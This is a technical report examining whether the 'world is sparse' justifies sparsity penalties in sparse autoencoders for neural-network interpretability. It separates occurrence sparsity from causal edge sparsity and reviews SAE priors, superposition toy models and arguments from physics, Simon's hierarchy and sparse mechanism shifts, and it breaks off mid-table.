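# Sparse causal structure in the world and sparsity priors in interpretability

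## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network is computing and to describe it in terms people can follow. Even a small network has thousands of internal values, so a full description can be very long, and many of the field's methods score an explanation worse if it uses many parts at once. The underlying assumption, that few components are non-zero, is called a sparsity prior. A method can impose this prior as a penalty or as a hard limit.

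One defence of the sparsity penalty is that the world itself is sparse. On this view, each thing has few direct causes and few things are present at any one time, so a good explanation of a network that has learned about the world should also have few active parts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) justifies its penalty partly by a "long-standing hypothesis that many natural latent variables in the world are sparse". The blog post *Why Not Sparse Hierarchical Graph Learning* (2025) goes further and suggests that local, sparse structure is what makes the world learnable at all, since learning would be extremely hard if billions of causes interacted behind every observation. These claims need to be kept separate, because the first is about how often a variable is active and the second is about how many causes it has.

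### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector, and in many layers each entry corresponds to one neuron. A neuron often stands for more than one thing. In a small language model, for example, Bricken and colleagues found a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

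Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three more precise definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. "Any function of the input" is too loose, because it makes a mixture of cat and car as good a feature as cat. "Any property humans understand" is too narrow, because a network might detect a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. They lean towards "any property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron", but concede that this is slightly circular. Researchers usually think of a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The classic evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where king minus man plus woman lands near queen, which suggests that one direction represents gender. The superposition hypothesis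 is that these directions can overlap, which would let a network store more features than it has dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover such directions. It takes an activation vector x and computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

The first line is the encoder. W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z has m entries, and each entry zᵢ is the activation of one latent, the SAE's basic unit. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's direction vᵢ by that latent's activation, then adds the results and a constant offset c to get x̂, the reconstructed activation vector. The m directions together form the dictionary, which usually has many more directions than the activation vector has entries. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512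 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 latents.

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions so as to minimise, on average over a great many activation vectors, the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by λ, a positive number that the researcher picks. With λ near zero, the SAE can use its whole dictionary on every input with almost no penalty. With λ very large, the loss is lowest when nearly every latent is off and x is rebuilt badly. Since ReLU never returns a negative number, the sum of the activations equals the sum of their absolute values, or L1 norm, usually written ‖z‖₁. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features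 in Language Models*, call the multiplier α and set it to 0.00086 in one of their main comparisons. The same loss appears in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

A toy case shows what the penalty does. Let x be (3, 4), and let the dictionary hold the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x perfectly with the first two latents, at activations 3 and 4, and pay 7λ. It can also rebuild x perfectly with the third latent alone, at activation 5, and pay 5λ. The loss favours the single latent. The number of active latents, whose average over inputs is called L0, drops here from two to one. Strictly, the loss charges for total activation and not for that count, but the total falls smoothly as training nudges the weights, while a count only jumps, so the total serves as a workable substitute. (It also needs a safeguard. Doubling the length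 of a direction would halve the activation required, so Cunningham and colleagues hold every direction to a fixed length.)

The vector (0.6, 0.8) may be a feature of the network, or it may only be shorthand for two features that happened to occur together. The loss is the same either way. Many papers call latents "features", which hides this question. In this report, a latent is a unit of the SAE, and it may or may not match a feature.

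Sparsity penalties were justified by appeal to the structure of the world before SAEs existed. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) fitted 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes with a loss of the same two-part form, and pointed out that the penalty can be read as a prior on how active each component will be. They expected sparsity because any one image needs only "a relatively small number of descriptors out of a much larger set". They obtained 144 patterns, most localised and oriented, much like the patterns to which cells in the visual cortex respond. This result is encouraging for the penalty, at least for images.

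### Direct causes and the Markov condition

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The graphs here have no loops unless the text says otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, with three equations:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

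The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the connection, the igniter and "meat on" are each 0 or 1. These are structural equations, with the effect on the left and its direct causes, called its parents, on the right. With the knob at 3 and everything else at 1, the meat comes out well done.

The equations are causal because they describe what happens under intervention. Suppose someone pours in kerosene, lights it with a match and holds the flame at 1. To model this, we replace the second equation with "flame = 1" and leave the others alone. The meat is now rare, and the gas level is still 3. The grill's graph has seven variables and six arrows, out of a possible 21 for a loop-free graph of that size, and no variable has more than two direct causes. But which causes are direct depends on which variables we list. If we remove gas level, the flame has three direct causes.

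Real systems are noisier than this. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the general form as Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ and Uᵢ for random influences that the model leaves out. If those random influences are independent of one another, the causal Markov condition follows, which means that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects. For example, the position of the knob is an excellent predictor of the state of the meat, but it adds no information once the size of the flame and whether the meat is on are known.

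*A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (2012) describes the condition as the "locality" of causality, since distant causes become irrelevant once the near ones are known. The condition does not limit how many near causes a variable can have. If the variables are put in any order and an arrow is drawn from each to every later one, the Markov condition holds for any probability distribution. The condition therefore restricts the distribution only through missing arrows, and how many are missing is a separate fact about the system.

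The converse assumption, causal faithfulness, is that every statistical independence in the data follows from the graph, and none arises because two effects happen to cancel. Interpretability researchers also use "faithfulness" in an unrelated sense, to mean how well an explanation matches what the network computes. For example, Bricken and colleagues use the language model's loss to measure how much of a layer's function their latents account for. In this report, "causal faithfulness" means the assumption about independences, and "explanation fidelity" means the match between an explanation and a network.

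### Four senses of sparsity

*Occurrence sparsity* means that few features are present in any one input. For example, a page about tax law is seldom also about Korean cooking and bird migration. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) states flatly that "Real-world concepts occur sparsely" when describing the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Those researchers built the sparsity into their synthetic data, so the models show what follows from occurrence sparsity but are not evidence that it exists in the world.

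*Edge sparsity* means that each variable has few direct causes, as on the grill.

*Shift sparsity* is the hypothesis that when the distribution of the data changes, only a few causal mechanisms have changed. A mechanism is the rule that produces one variable from its direct causes. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the countries, but the physics that turns altitude into temperature is nearly the same, so only one of the two mechanisms changes. If the same data are described in the reverse order, with temperature first and then altitude given temperature, both parts of the description change. Some methods now build in this hypothesis. For example, *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), a method with applications to social surveys, gives each mechanism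 a probability of changing in a new domain and puts a prior with a small mean on that probability.

*Computation sparsity* means that a network uses few of its parts, or few connections between them, on any one input. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) presents an extreme case, in which language models trained on Python code have most of their weights at exactly zero. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only a few of its blocks, also uses few parts at a time, although almost none of its weights are zero. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* similarly distinguishes features that rarely activate from features with few connections to one another.

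Two systems of six variables show how much the first two senses can differ. The first is a chain of physical quantities in a hill-town kitchen. Altitude sets the air pressure, air pressure sets the temperature at which water boils, and that temperature sets how long a potato takes to cook. Cooking time sets how much gas the burner uses, which sets how much carbon dioxide it releases. Other influences, such as the weather and the size of the potato, enter as noise. A loop-free graph on six variables can hold 15 arrows, and this one has five. Yet all six quantities are non-zero in every kitchen. They are almost always non-zero even when measured as differences from their averages, since hardly any kitchen is exactly average in any of them.

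The second system consists of six mishaps that might happen on a street on a given night, in this order: lightning, a power cut, a fire, a burglar alarm going off, an emergency call and a road closure. Each has a 0.1% chance by itself, and each one that happens adds ten percentage points to the chance of every later one. All 15 possible arrows are present, and each is strong, since one mishap makes any later one about a hundred times as likely. Still, nothing happens on 99.4% of nights, and the average number of mishaps per night is below 0.008. Judea Pearl's *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Causality*, has a two-variable version of the same pattern, in which a burglary raises the chance of an alarm from 1% to 95%, but burglaries happen on one night in ten thousand.

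| System | Arrows (of 15 possible) | Average number of variables non-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen chain | 5 | 6 |
| Linked mishaps | 15 | 0.008 |

Shift sparsity can hold in both systems. A more efficient burner changes one mechanism in the kitchen, and better lightning protection on the power lines changes one in the street. Neither system determines whether computation sparsity holds, because a network could predict the carbon dioxide from the altitude with a few weights or with millions.

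### The argument in three links

With the terms in place, the defence of the penalty comes to this:

1. The world is sparse, in some stated sense.
2. A trained network represents the world's own variables, and not some other set that happens to serve its task.
3. The penalty rewards sparsity in the same sense as link 1.

Any of the three can fail while the others hold. If any one fails, this defence of the penalty fails too, though the penalty may still be worth having for other reasons.

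For link 1, suppose a market sets six prices one after another, each depending on all the earlier ones. A network might represent all six perfectly, and an SAE would penalize active latents, which is the right penalty if the claim is that few variables are active at once. But that claim is false here because no price is ever zero. A claim of edge sparsity would also be false, because the causal graph contains every possible arrow.

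Link 2 can fail even in an extremely sparse world. Bricken and colleagues consider a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, is present at a time, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the network is certain of the word a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its prediction among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always has to split its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that represents "A or B", which is not a natural variable. They also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still mixed unrelated things. They remain agnostic about whether networks are really made of features, though they take the recurrence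 of similar features in different models as a sign that features are more than a convenient description.

Link 3 is probably the easiest to overlook, because the word "sparse" appears on both sides of it. Suppose a network represents all six kitchen quantities, each along its own direction. Link 1 is true in the edge sense, and link 2 is true as well. But an SAE with one latent for each quantity would be penalised for six active latents on every input. In a higher kitchen, the air pressure and boiling point are lower, and the cooking time, gas use and carbon dioxide are greater. Because the six are so tightly linked, a latent for "kitchen at about 2,000 metres" could stand in for several of them with a smaller penalty, just as (0.6, 0.8) did for the other two directions. The penalty therefore pushes the SAE away from the true variables, even though the world's causal structure is about as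 simple as six variables allow.

Someone who argues from edge sparsity would do better to penalise connections, as the weight-sparse models in effect do. That would require a stronger version of link 2, in which the network contains the world's variables and also computes each one from its direct causes. But a network that needs only the carbon dioxide figure can skip the air pressure, the boiling point and the potato.

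## What a sparsity penalty assumes about the data

Link 3 depends on what the penalty rewards. A penalty on a code is equivalent to an assumption about how probable that code was before anyone saw the data, so the standard way to find out what the penalty rewards is to work backwards from the loss to the kind of data for which it would be the right loss.

### The penalty as a prior

Suppose every activation vector x arises as follows. Each latent takes a value zᵢ, independently of the others, from an exponential distribution with mean s. The density is (1/s) exp(−zᵢ/s) for positive values, so small values are common and large ones rare. The vector x is then the sum c + z₁v₁ + … + zₘvₘ plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, with variance σ² in each entry. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a code z given x is proportional to how well the code predicts x, times how probable the code was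 to begin with:

exp(−‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ²) × exp(−(z₁ + … + zₘ) / s)

The most probable code makes this product as large as possible, which is the same as making minus its logarithm as small as possible. Taking that logarithm and multiplying through by 2σ² gives

‖x − x̂‖² + (2σ²/s)(z₁ + … + zₘ)

This is the SAE's loss, with λ = 2σ²/s. If latents can also be negative, the exponential becomes a Laplace distribution (an exponential mirrored around zero) and the sum becomes the L1 norm. *Bayesian and L1 Approaches to Sparse Unsupervised Learning* (2011) states this equivalence directly. λ should therefore be large when the data are noisy and small when features are typically strong, but in practice researchers tune it by trial and error.

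In the earlier toy case, one latent at 5 and a pair at 3 and 4 both rebuilt x = (3, 4) perfectly. Only the prior therefore favors one code over the other, and with s = 1 it makes the single latent e² (about 7.4) times as probable as the pair.

The exponential prior implied by the L1 penalty almost never produces a value of exactly zero. If the world matched this prior, every latent would be active on every input, and only about a tenth of them would be below a tenth of their mean. The zeros come from reporting only the single most probable code. For one latent whose direction has length one, the loss is (a − z)² + λz plus a constant, where a is the amount of x that lies along that direction. The loss is smallest at z = 0 if a is below λ/2 and at z = a − λ/2 otherwise, so the penalty switches off weak latents and shrinks all the others by the same amount.

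*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) tested for this shrinkage by fixing which latents were active in trained SAEs and re-optimising only their activation values. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the activations rose on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them.

A prior that gives positive probability to exact zeros would represent sparsity more accurately. *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (2022) uses a prior in which each latent is exactly zero with some probability and otherwise follows an exponential distribution. But this prior has infinite density at zero, so the most probable code is all zeros whatever the data are, and one has to sample codes instead of picking the most probable one.

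### Independence, scale and count

The derivation multiplied m densities together, which is valid only if the latents are independent. Under this prior, lightning has no bearing on whether there is a power cut. The independence assumption fails for both the street of linked mishaps and the images that inspired the method. Braun (2021), in *Lecture 15 Sparse coding 2020*, notes that oriented filters at nearby places in a natural image typically respond in statistically dependent ways.

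The loss also averages over inputs, which amounts to assuming that they are independent of one another. A language model's inputs are successive tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on the activations of two pretrained language models. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation vector. The activations also occupied steadily more dimensions later in the text, whereas a fixed prior implies that the number of active features has the same distribution at every position.

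The penalty also assumes, less obviously, that all latents have the same scale, since the derivation used one s, and so one λ, for every latent. If λ/2 is 0.1, the penalty shrinks a feature whose usual strength is 3 by about 3%, but it shrinks one whose usual strength is 0.3 by a third and often removes it altogether. A single mean also can't distinguish a feature that is often weakly present from one that is rarely present but strong. *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (2023) relaxes the equal-scale assumption by fitting a separate scale for each latent, but the standard SAE loss does not.

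The L1 penalty lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, whereas the TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work, fixes it. The encoder keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. This removes λ and the shrinkage, but it assumes that every input contains the same number of features, so a blank line gets as many latents as a dense paragraph of case law. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to constrain the average number.

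Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, constrained only the average number of active latents per input. For a batch of n inputs, they kept the n × k largest activations across the whole batch. Some inputs then used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the inputs with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries almost no information. A latent need not be a feature, so these counts don't directly measure the number of features, but they are hard to reconcile with a constant number of features per input. BatchTopK also reconstructed activations better than TopK did at the same average number of active latents.

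Lubana and colleagues work out the matching prior for each of these SAEs and for a fourth, the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent its own threshold and directly penalises the number of active latents.

| SAE | Number active on one input | Which ones | Size when active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | not fixed | independent of one another | exponential, with one mean for all |
| TopK | exactly k | every set of k equally likely | uniform over one common range |
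| BatchTopK | k on average | every set of a given size equally likely | uniform over one common range |
| JumpReLU | free, but each one costs the same | every set of a given size equally likely | uniform over one common range |

TopK latents are not quite independent. With k = 2 and six latents, each is active a third of the time, but when one is active, each of the others has only a one-in-five chance of being active. Every pair is still equally likely, so lightning is as likely to occur with a power cut as with a road closure.

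### Sparse codes for natural images

The best-known support for the assumption that a few active parts suffice comes from vision. Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (*Nature*, 1996) used patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The method learned 192 patterns to rebuild each patch as a weighted sum, with the same two-part loss as their study of smaller patches. After about 400,000 presentations, the great majority of the patterns were again localised and oriented, and each was tuned to a particular scale. They looked like short pieces of edge, though stubbier than the edges that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to (about 1.3 times as long as wide, against roughly 2).

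Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure". Sparse codes alone don't confirm this, because the penalty makes any code sparser. So they compared learned patterns with random ones under the same penalty. They measured the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a distribution is sharply peaked at its centre with occasional very large values. Kurtosis was 7.0 with the random patterns and 20 with the learned ones, and the entropy of the weights fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. Since the penalty was the same in both cases, the difference must come from some regularity in the photographs that random patterns miss.

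Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that are spread over the whole patch. These patterns look the same when the images' phases are scrambled, even though scrambling destroys the edges that the sparse method picks up on.

The shape of the prior seems to matter little here. Three different penalties, including L1, gave qualitatively similar patterns. The main run used log(1 + x²), which corresponds to a Cauchy distribution. The method still makes the other assumptions. Olshausen and Field note that reading the penalty as a prior requires independent weights, and during training they rescaled the patterns to keep the variance of every weight equal. They also tested the method on artificial images made from sparse pixels, sparse gratings and sparse edge-like patches, and it recovered the components each time. These tests show that the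 method finds sparse structure when it is present, but none of them used images with dense components, so they don't show what it would return for those.

The finding is about how many pieces of edge are needed to describe a patch of a photograph. It is good evidence of occurrence sparsity at that level of description. It has no bearing on how many causes an edge has, and applying it to concepts in text requires a further argument.

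### What sparsity buys

A network with 512 neurons in a layer might seem to have no room for 131,072 features, since 512 numbers can't normally determine 131,072 unknowns. They can if almost all the unknowns are zero, and the mathematics of compressed sensing makes this precise. Two codes that each have at most k non-zero entries can be confused only if their difference vanishes under measurement, and that difference has at most 2k non-zero entries. So the measurements only have to keep sparse differences away from zero, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows why about 2k log(n/2k) random measurements are enough for n unknowns. In its general form, the condition on the number of measurements m is

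m ≥ C · k · log(n/k)

for some constant C. According to *Do log factors matter?* (2019), no method that is robust to small errors can manage with asymptotically fewer.

*Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) proves that 2k ln n random measurements suffice, with high probability, to recover a given code with k active features out of n by minimising the L1 norm. For 20 active features out of 131,072, that is 2 × 20 × 11.78, or about 471 measurements, which just fits into 512 neurons. For 40 active features it is about 943, which is too many. A guarantee that covers every possible set of 20 features at once requires more measurements, about 2,400 by the bound in Rudelson's *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation*. These theorems assume that the directions are random and already known. An SAE has to learn the directions, and there is no reason to expect a network's directions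 to be random.

Elhage and colleagues asked whether a trained network would use this room. Their toy model squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and tries to get x back:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The basic experiment has 20 features, and h has five entries. Each feature is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, independently of the other features. The loss weights the squared error on feature i by 0.7ⁱ, so each feature counts 30% less than the one before.

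When every feature is always present (S = 0), the model gives each of the five most important features its own orthogonal direction and ignores the other fifteen. A linear model does the same at any S. As S rises, the ReLU model begins to represent more features, starting with the less important ones. At first, pairs of features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. At high sparsity, all the features share dimensions, and the model uses negative offsets to filter out the resulting weak interference.

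When two features share a line and point in opposite directions, the model recovers either one intact if it appears alone, because the ReLU removes the negative value it produces for the other. When both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the model outputs nothing. If each feature is independently present half the time, a third of the inputs that contain either feature contain both. If each is present 5% of the time, that share falls below 3%, and representing a second feature is well worth the occasional loss.

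Elhage and colleagues chose sparse data deliberately because, they say, many features of the world "seem to be sparse in the sense that they only rarely occur". They point out that most positions in an image don't contain a horizontal edge, a curve or a dog's head, and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. They cite Olshausen's later work on images for the general idea. These examples are persuasive but may not be representative, because somebody who picks features by thinking of nameable things will tend to think of rare ones. Other features, such as sentence length, formality and position in the document, are properties of nearly every token.

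A small network will therefore store more features than it has dimensions if the features are rare and roughly independent. It did not do so in the S = 0 run, where the features were always present. Correlation also changes the outcome. Another experiment had six features in two dimensions, grouped into three pairs whose members always appeared together. When each pair was present up to about 5% of the time, the model represented all six features separately. Above about 25%, it represented each pair with a single direction for the sum of its two members, so even a perfect SAE could recover only the sums.

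Real networks have neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but these mixed neurons are weak evidence that the networks' features are sparse. Superposition needs sparse features and would produce mixed neurons, and Elhage and colleagues count the mixed neurons in real networks as support for their models. But Bricken and colleagues got mixed neurons from the training loss alone, with only one neuron active at a time. Elhage and colleagues list how rare the features of real models are, and how realistic the toy models are, as open questions.

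### The geometry each SAE can see

Besides its prior over codes, an SAE makes an assumption through its encoder, a single layer whose form restricts which inputs a latent can respond to. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out these regions of input space and tests what happens when concepts don't fit them.

A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, so its active region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can single out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. JumpReLU latents have the same limitation. A TopK latent is active when its weighted sum is among the k largest, so its active region is a set of pyramids that meet at their tips. It can separate concepts that lie at different angles, but because k is the same for every concept, each must take up the same number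 of dimensions.

In one experiment, Hindupur and colleagues used clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster representing a concept. Only the clusters far from the origin could be separated with a straight line. They scored each latent with F1, which combines how often the latent is right when it fires with how many of the concept's points it fires on, and is 1 for a perfect match. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on separable clusters but never above 0.5 on the others. TopK latents did rather poorly on both kinds of cluster.

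Another experiment went after TopK. Five clusters in a 128-dimensional space had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of their own. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded that cluster's dimension, so a k that suits the smallest cluster fails on the other four, and one that suits the largest is far too generous for the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active latents from cluster to cluster and mostly coped. (A badly chosen k can also distort the latents themselves, which is a matter for a later section.)

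The same pattern appeared, less clearly, in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. Different parts of speech needed different values of k, and ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched some parts of speech better than others. Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE, SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between the input and a learned prototype. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster and did best on activations from DINOv2, a vision model. They designed SpaDE around the two properties that the synthetic tests probe, so its success there is less informative than the other SAEs' failures. They acknowledge that SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts.

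In all of these experiments, every input belonged to exactly one cluster, part of speech or image class. The SAEs failed even though concepts occurred as sparsely as possible. Describing a single concept with 126 dimensions takes about 126 active latents, so an input with few concepts has few active latents only if each concept occupies about one direction.

### What the penalty leaves out

All the penalties in this section are functions of the latent activations on an input. They increase with the number of active latents or the strength of their activations, so they favor occurrence sparsity. None of them includes a term for causal arrows between variables.

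In the true graph of the gas grill, two arrows run to the flame, one from the gas level and one from the igniter. A graph with three arrows can produce exactly the same probabilities. In that graph, the gas level depends on the flame, and the igniter depends on both (if there is gas but no flame, the igniter must be off). Because the two graphs generate the same data, any SAE has the same loss under both, and no choice of λ or k can favor the graph with fewer arrows.

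If anything, the independence assumption conflicts with edge sparsity. Independent latents correspond to a graph with no arrows between them. If one feature causes another, the two are statistically dependent (unless effects happen to cancel), and the prior is wrong about them. Even when each variable has only one or two direct causes, many variables are still dependent.

Measurements on a real model suggest that the number of connections can fall as the number of active latents rises. Gao and colleagues deleted latents one at a time from SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model, and counted roughly how many of the model's output scores changed over the next several tokens. Latents had narrower effects in SAEs with larger k, where more latents are active at once. The trend held until k reached 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the activations themselves. Sparse connections therefore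 have to be trained for separately, as in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders: Sparsify Computations, Not Just Activations* (2025).

Link 1 must therefore be a claim about how often features are present. Evidence that things have few direct causes does not by itself support that claim.

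## Theoretical reasons to expect few direct causes

Arguments that things have few direct causes matter because methods that penalise connections depend on them, and people who claim that the world is sparse often appeal to them. These arguments can't support a penalty on active latents by themselves.

### Locality in physics

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, start from a puzzle. A greyscale image with a million pixels, each with 256 possible values, can take 256^1,000,000 forms. An arbitrary rule for how likely each form is to show a cat would be a list of that many numbers, yet networks with a few million parameters classify images well. Lin and colleagues explain this by the physical origin of the data:

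1. Things directly affect only what is in their immediate vicinity.
2. Physical laws combine only a few quantities at a time.
3. The data that networks learn from come from processes that obey these laws.
4. So most of the possible interactions in the data are absent, and a small network can model the rest.

To make this exact, they take the probability p(x) of the data x, given its category, and expand minus its logarithm as a polynomial:

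−ln p(x) = h + Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ hᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

Each coefficient after the first two terms measures an interaction between the variables it multiplies. In physics the highest degree is typically between 2 and 4, and it is 4 in the standard model of particle physics. Locality sets almost all of the remaining coefficients to zero, so the number left grows only in proportion to the number of variables. For example, a polynomial of degree 2 in the air pressures recorded at 1,000 successive moments has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring moments interact, a few thousand are left, and if the same rule also holds at every moment, only three remain.

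This argument would imply edge sparsity but not occurrence sparsity, since the air pressure in a recording is hardly ever exactly at its average. The last reduction, from a few thousand numbers to three, comes from the same links repeating, not from missing links.

The main difficulty is that locality holds for microscopic variables, and people mostly name coarser ones. Lin and colleagues concede that a simple system usually looks complicated once we discard some of its variables or observe only mixtures of them. For example, suppose each cell on a square grid interacts with its four neighbours. Dropping one cell from the description removes its four links but generally adds six among its neighbours, which had no direct links to one another. Skipping time steps can add many more. Suppose a cell's state depends on its own state and its neighbours' states one step earlier, so that it has five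 direct causes. If we observe only every hundredth step, it has up to 20,201, the number of cells within a hundred moves.

Some coarse variables do interact locally. Lin and colleagues give the example of a magnet, where each block of neighbouring atoms interacts almost entirely with the blocks next to it. But inflation, unlike these blocks, has no position, so it has no neighbours in the sense that premise 1 requires.

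Lin and colleagues also point out that complex data often arise through a sequence of simple steps, each depending only on the one before. In their example, the choice of cat or dog determines the animal's shape, colouring and posture, and these determine the image. Such a sequence has few stages, but a stage can contain many variables, and a single pixel may depend on nearly everything about the animal's shape and posture.

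Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, doubt that simple laws explain the success of deep neural networks with images. They argue that correlations between pairs of pixels are enough to tell whether two pixels belong to the same object, but that telling a dog from a cat takes correlations among many pixels at once. They compare this to a material made of alternating layers of conductor and insulator. If the two are present in equal amounts and have thermal conductivities of 100 and 1, the effective conductivity is 50.5 along the layers but only about 2 across them. The components and their proportions are the same in both directions, so the difference comes entirely from how they are arranged.

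This is a good reason not to infer simple large-scale behaviour from simple laws. It is a weaker objection to edge sparsity, because it concerns working out a label from pixels, and the pixels don't cause the object they show. Lin and colleagues also expect going from pixels to label to be more complicated than going from label to pixels.

### Stable parts and weak links

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argues about large-scale systems directly. In his parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, then combines ten of those into a larger unit, and so on, so an interruption costs only the unit in hand. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus completes about 44 attempts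 in a million, while Hora completes nine units out of ten. Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000.)

He argues from this that complex systems evolve much faster when stable intermediate forms exist. The complex systems that have had time to appear should therefore mostly be hierarchies, with parts that are themselves made of parts.

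Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the links within each part are strong and the links between parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a perfectly insulated building with solid walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will even out within hours, but differences between rooms will take days to even out. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the other rooms only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. Simon generalises this to an "empty world hypothesis" that most things are only weakly connected with most other things.

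This would produce approximate edge sparsity, with few strong links between parts but possibly dense links within them. If 100 variables fall into ten blocks of ten, 450 of the 4,950 pairs lie within a block. Even if all 450 are strongly linked, the other 91% of pairs have at most a weak link, though each variable is still strongly linked to nine others.

The parable gives a reason to expect stable units, but not a reason to expect weak links between finished ones. In a working watch, the units have to drive one another or the hands won't move. Simon's separate reason for expecting weak links is that the capacity for strong interaction often runs out. An atom can form only so many strong bonds, and once it has formed them, only weaker forces are left to hold molecules together. Similarly, a person can hold only one conversation at a time and can't be close friends with very many people.

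This seems the better argument for few direct causes, because it limits the number of strong links any one thing can have. It has exceptions, though. Simon notes that prices and quantities in an economy depend mostly on a few others, but that consumption has strong links to most other sectors.

Simon also raises a selection problem. If some complex systems are not hierarchical, people may fail to notice or understand them, because they would have to keep track of too many interactions at once. The systems scientists describe would then make the world look more decomposable than it is. Simon leaves open how much of the apparent hierarchy comes from this, though he thinks the evolutionary explanation is at least half the truth.

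### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Researchers in causal inference often appeal to a different kind of simplicity, which concerns what happens when a system changes. Schölkopf and colleagues write the joint distribution of the variables as a product with one factor for each mechanism:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × P(X₂ | PA₂) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ. According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing one factor does not change the others, and knowing one factor gives no information about another. The variables can still be strongly dependent, because the principle concerns the rules that produce them, not their values.

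The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that a small change in a distribution "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously". This is supposed to follow from the independence of mechanisms. Any real distribution is a product of mechanisms, so when it changes, at least one mechanism must have changed, and changing one doesn't change the others.

As an example, take a stretch of road on winter nights, where frost causes ice and ice causes accidents. There is frost on 20% of nights. Ice forms on 80% of frosty nights and 5% of other nights. There is an accident on 10% of icy nights and 2% of nights without ice. The council then starts to grit the road on frosty nights, so that ice forms on only 30% of them. One mechanism has changed. But we can also factor the same distribution backwards, starting with accidents:

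P(accident) × P(ice | accident) × P(frost | ice)

| Factor | Before gritting | After gritting |
|---|---|---|
| *Causal order* | | |
| P(frost) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P(ice given frost) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
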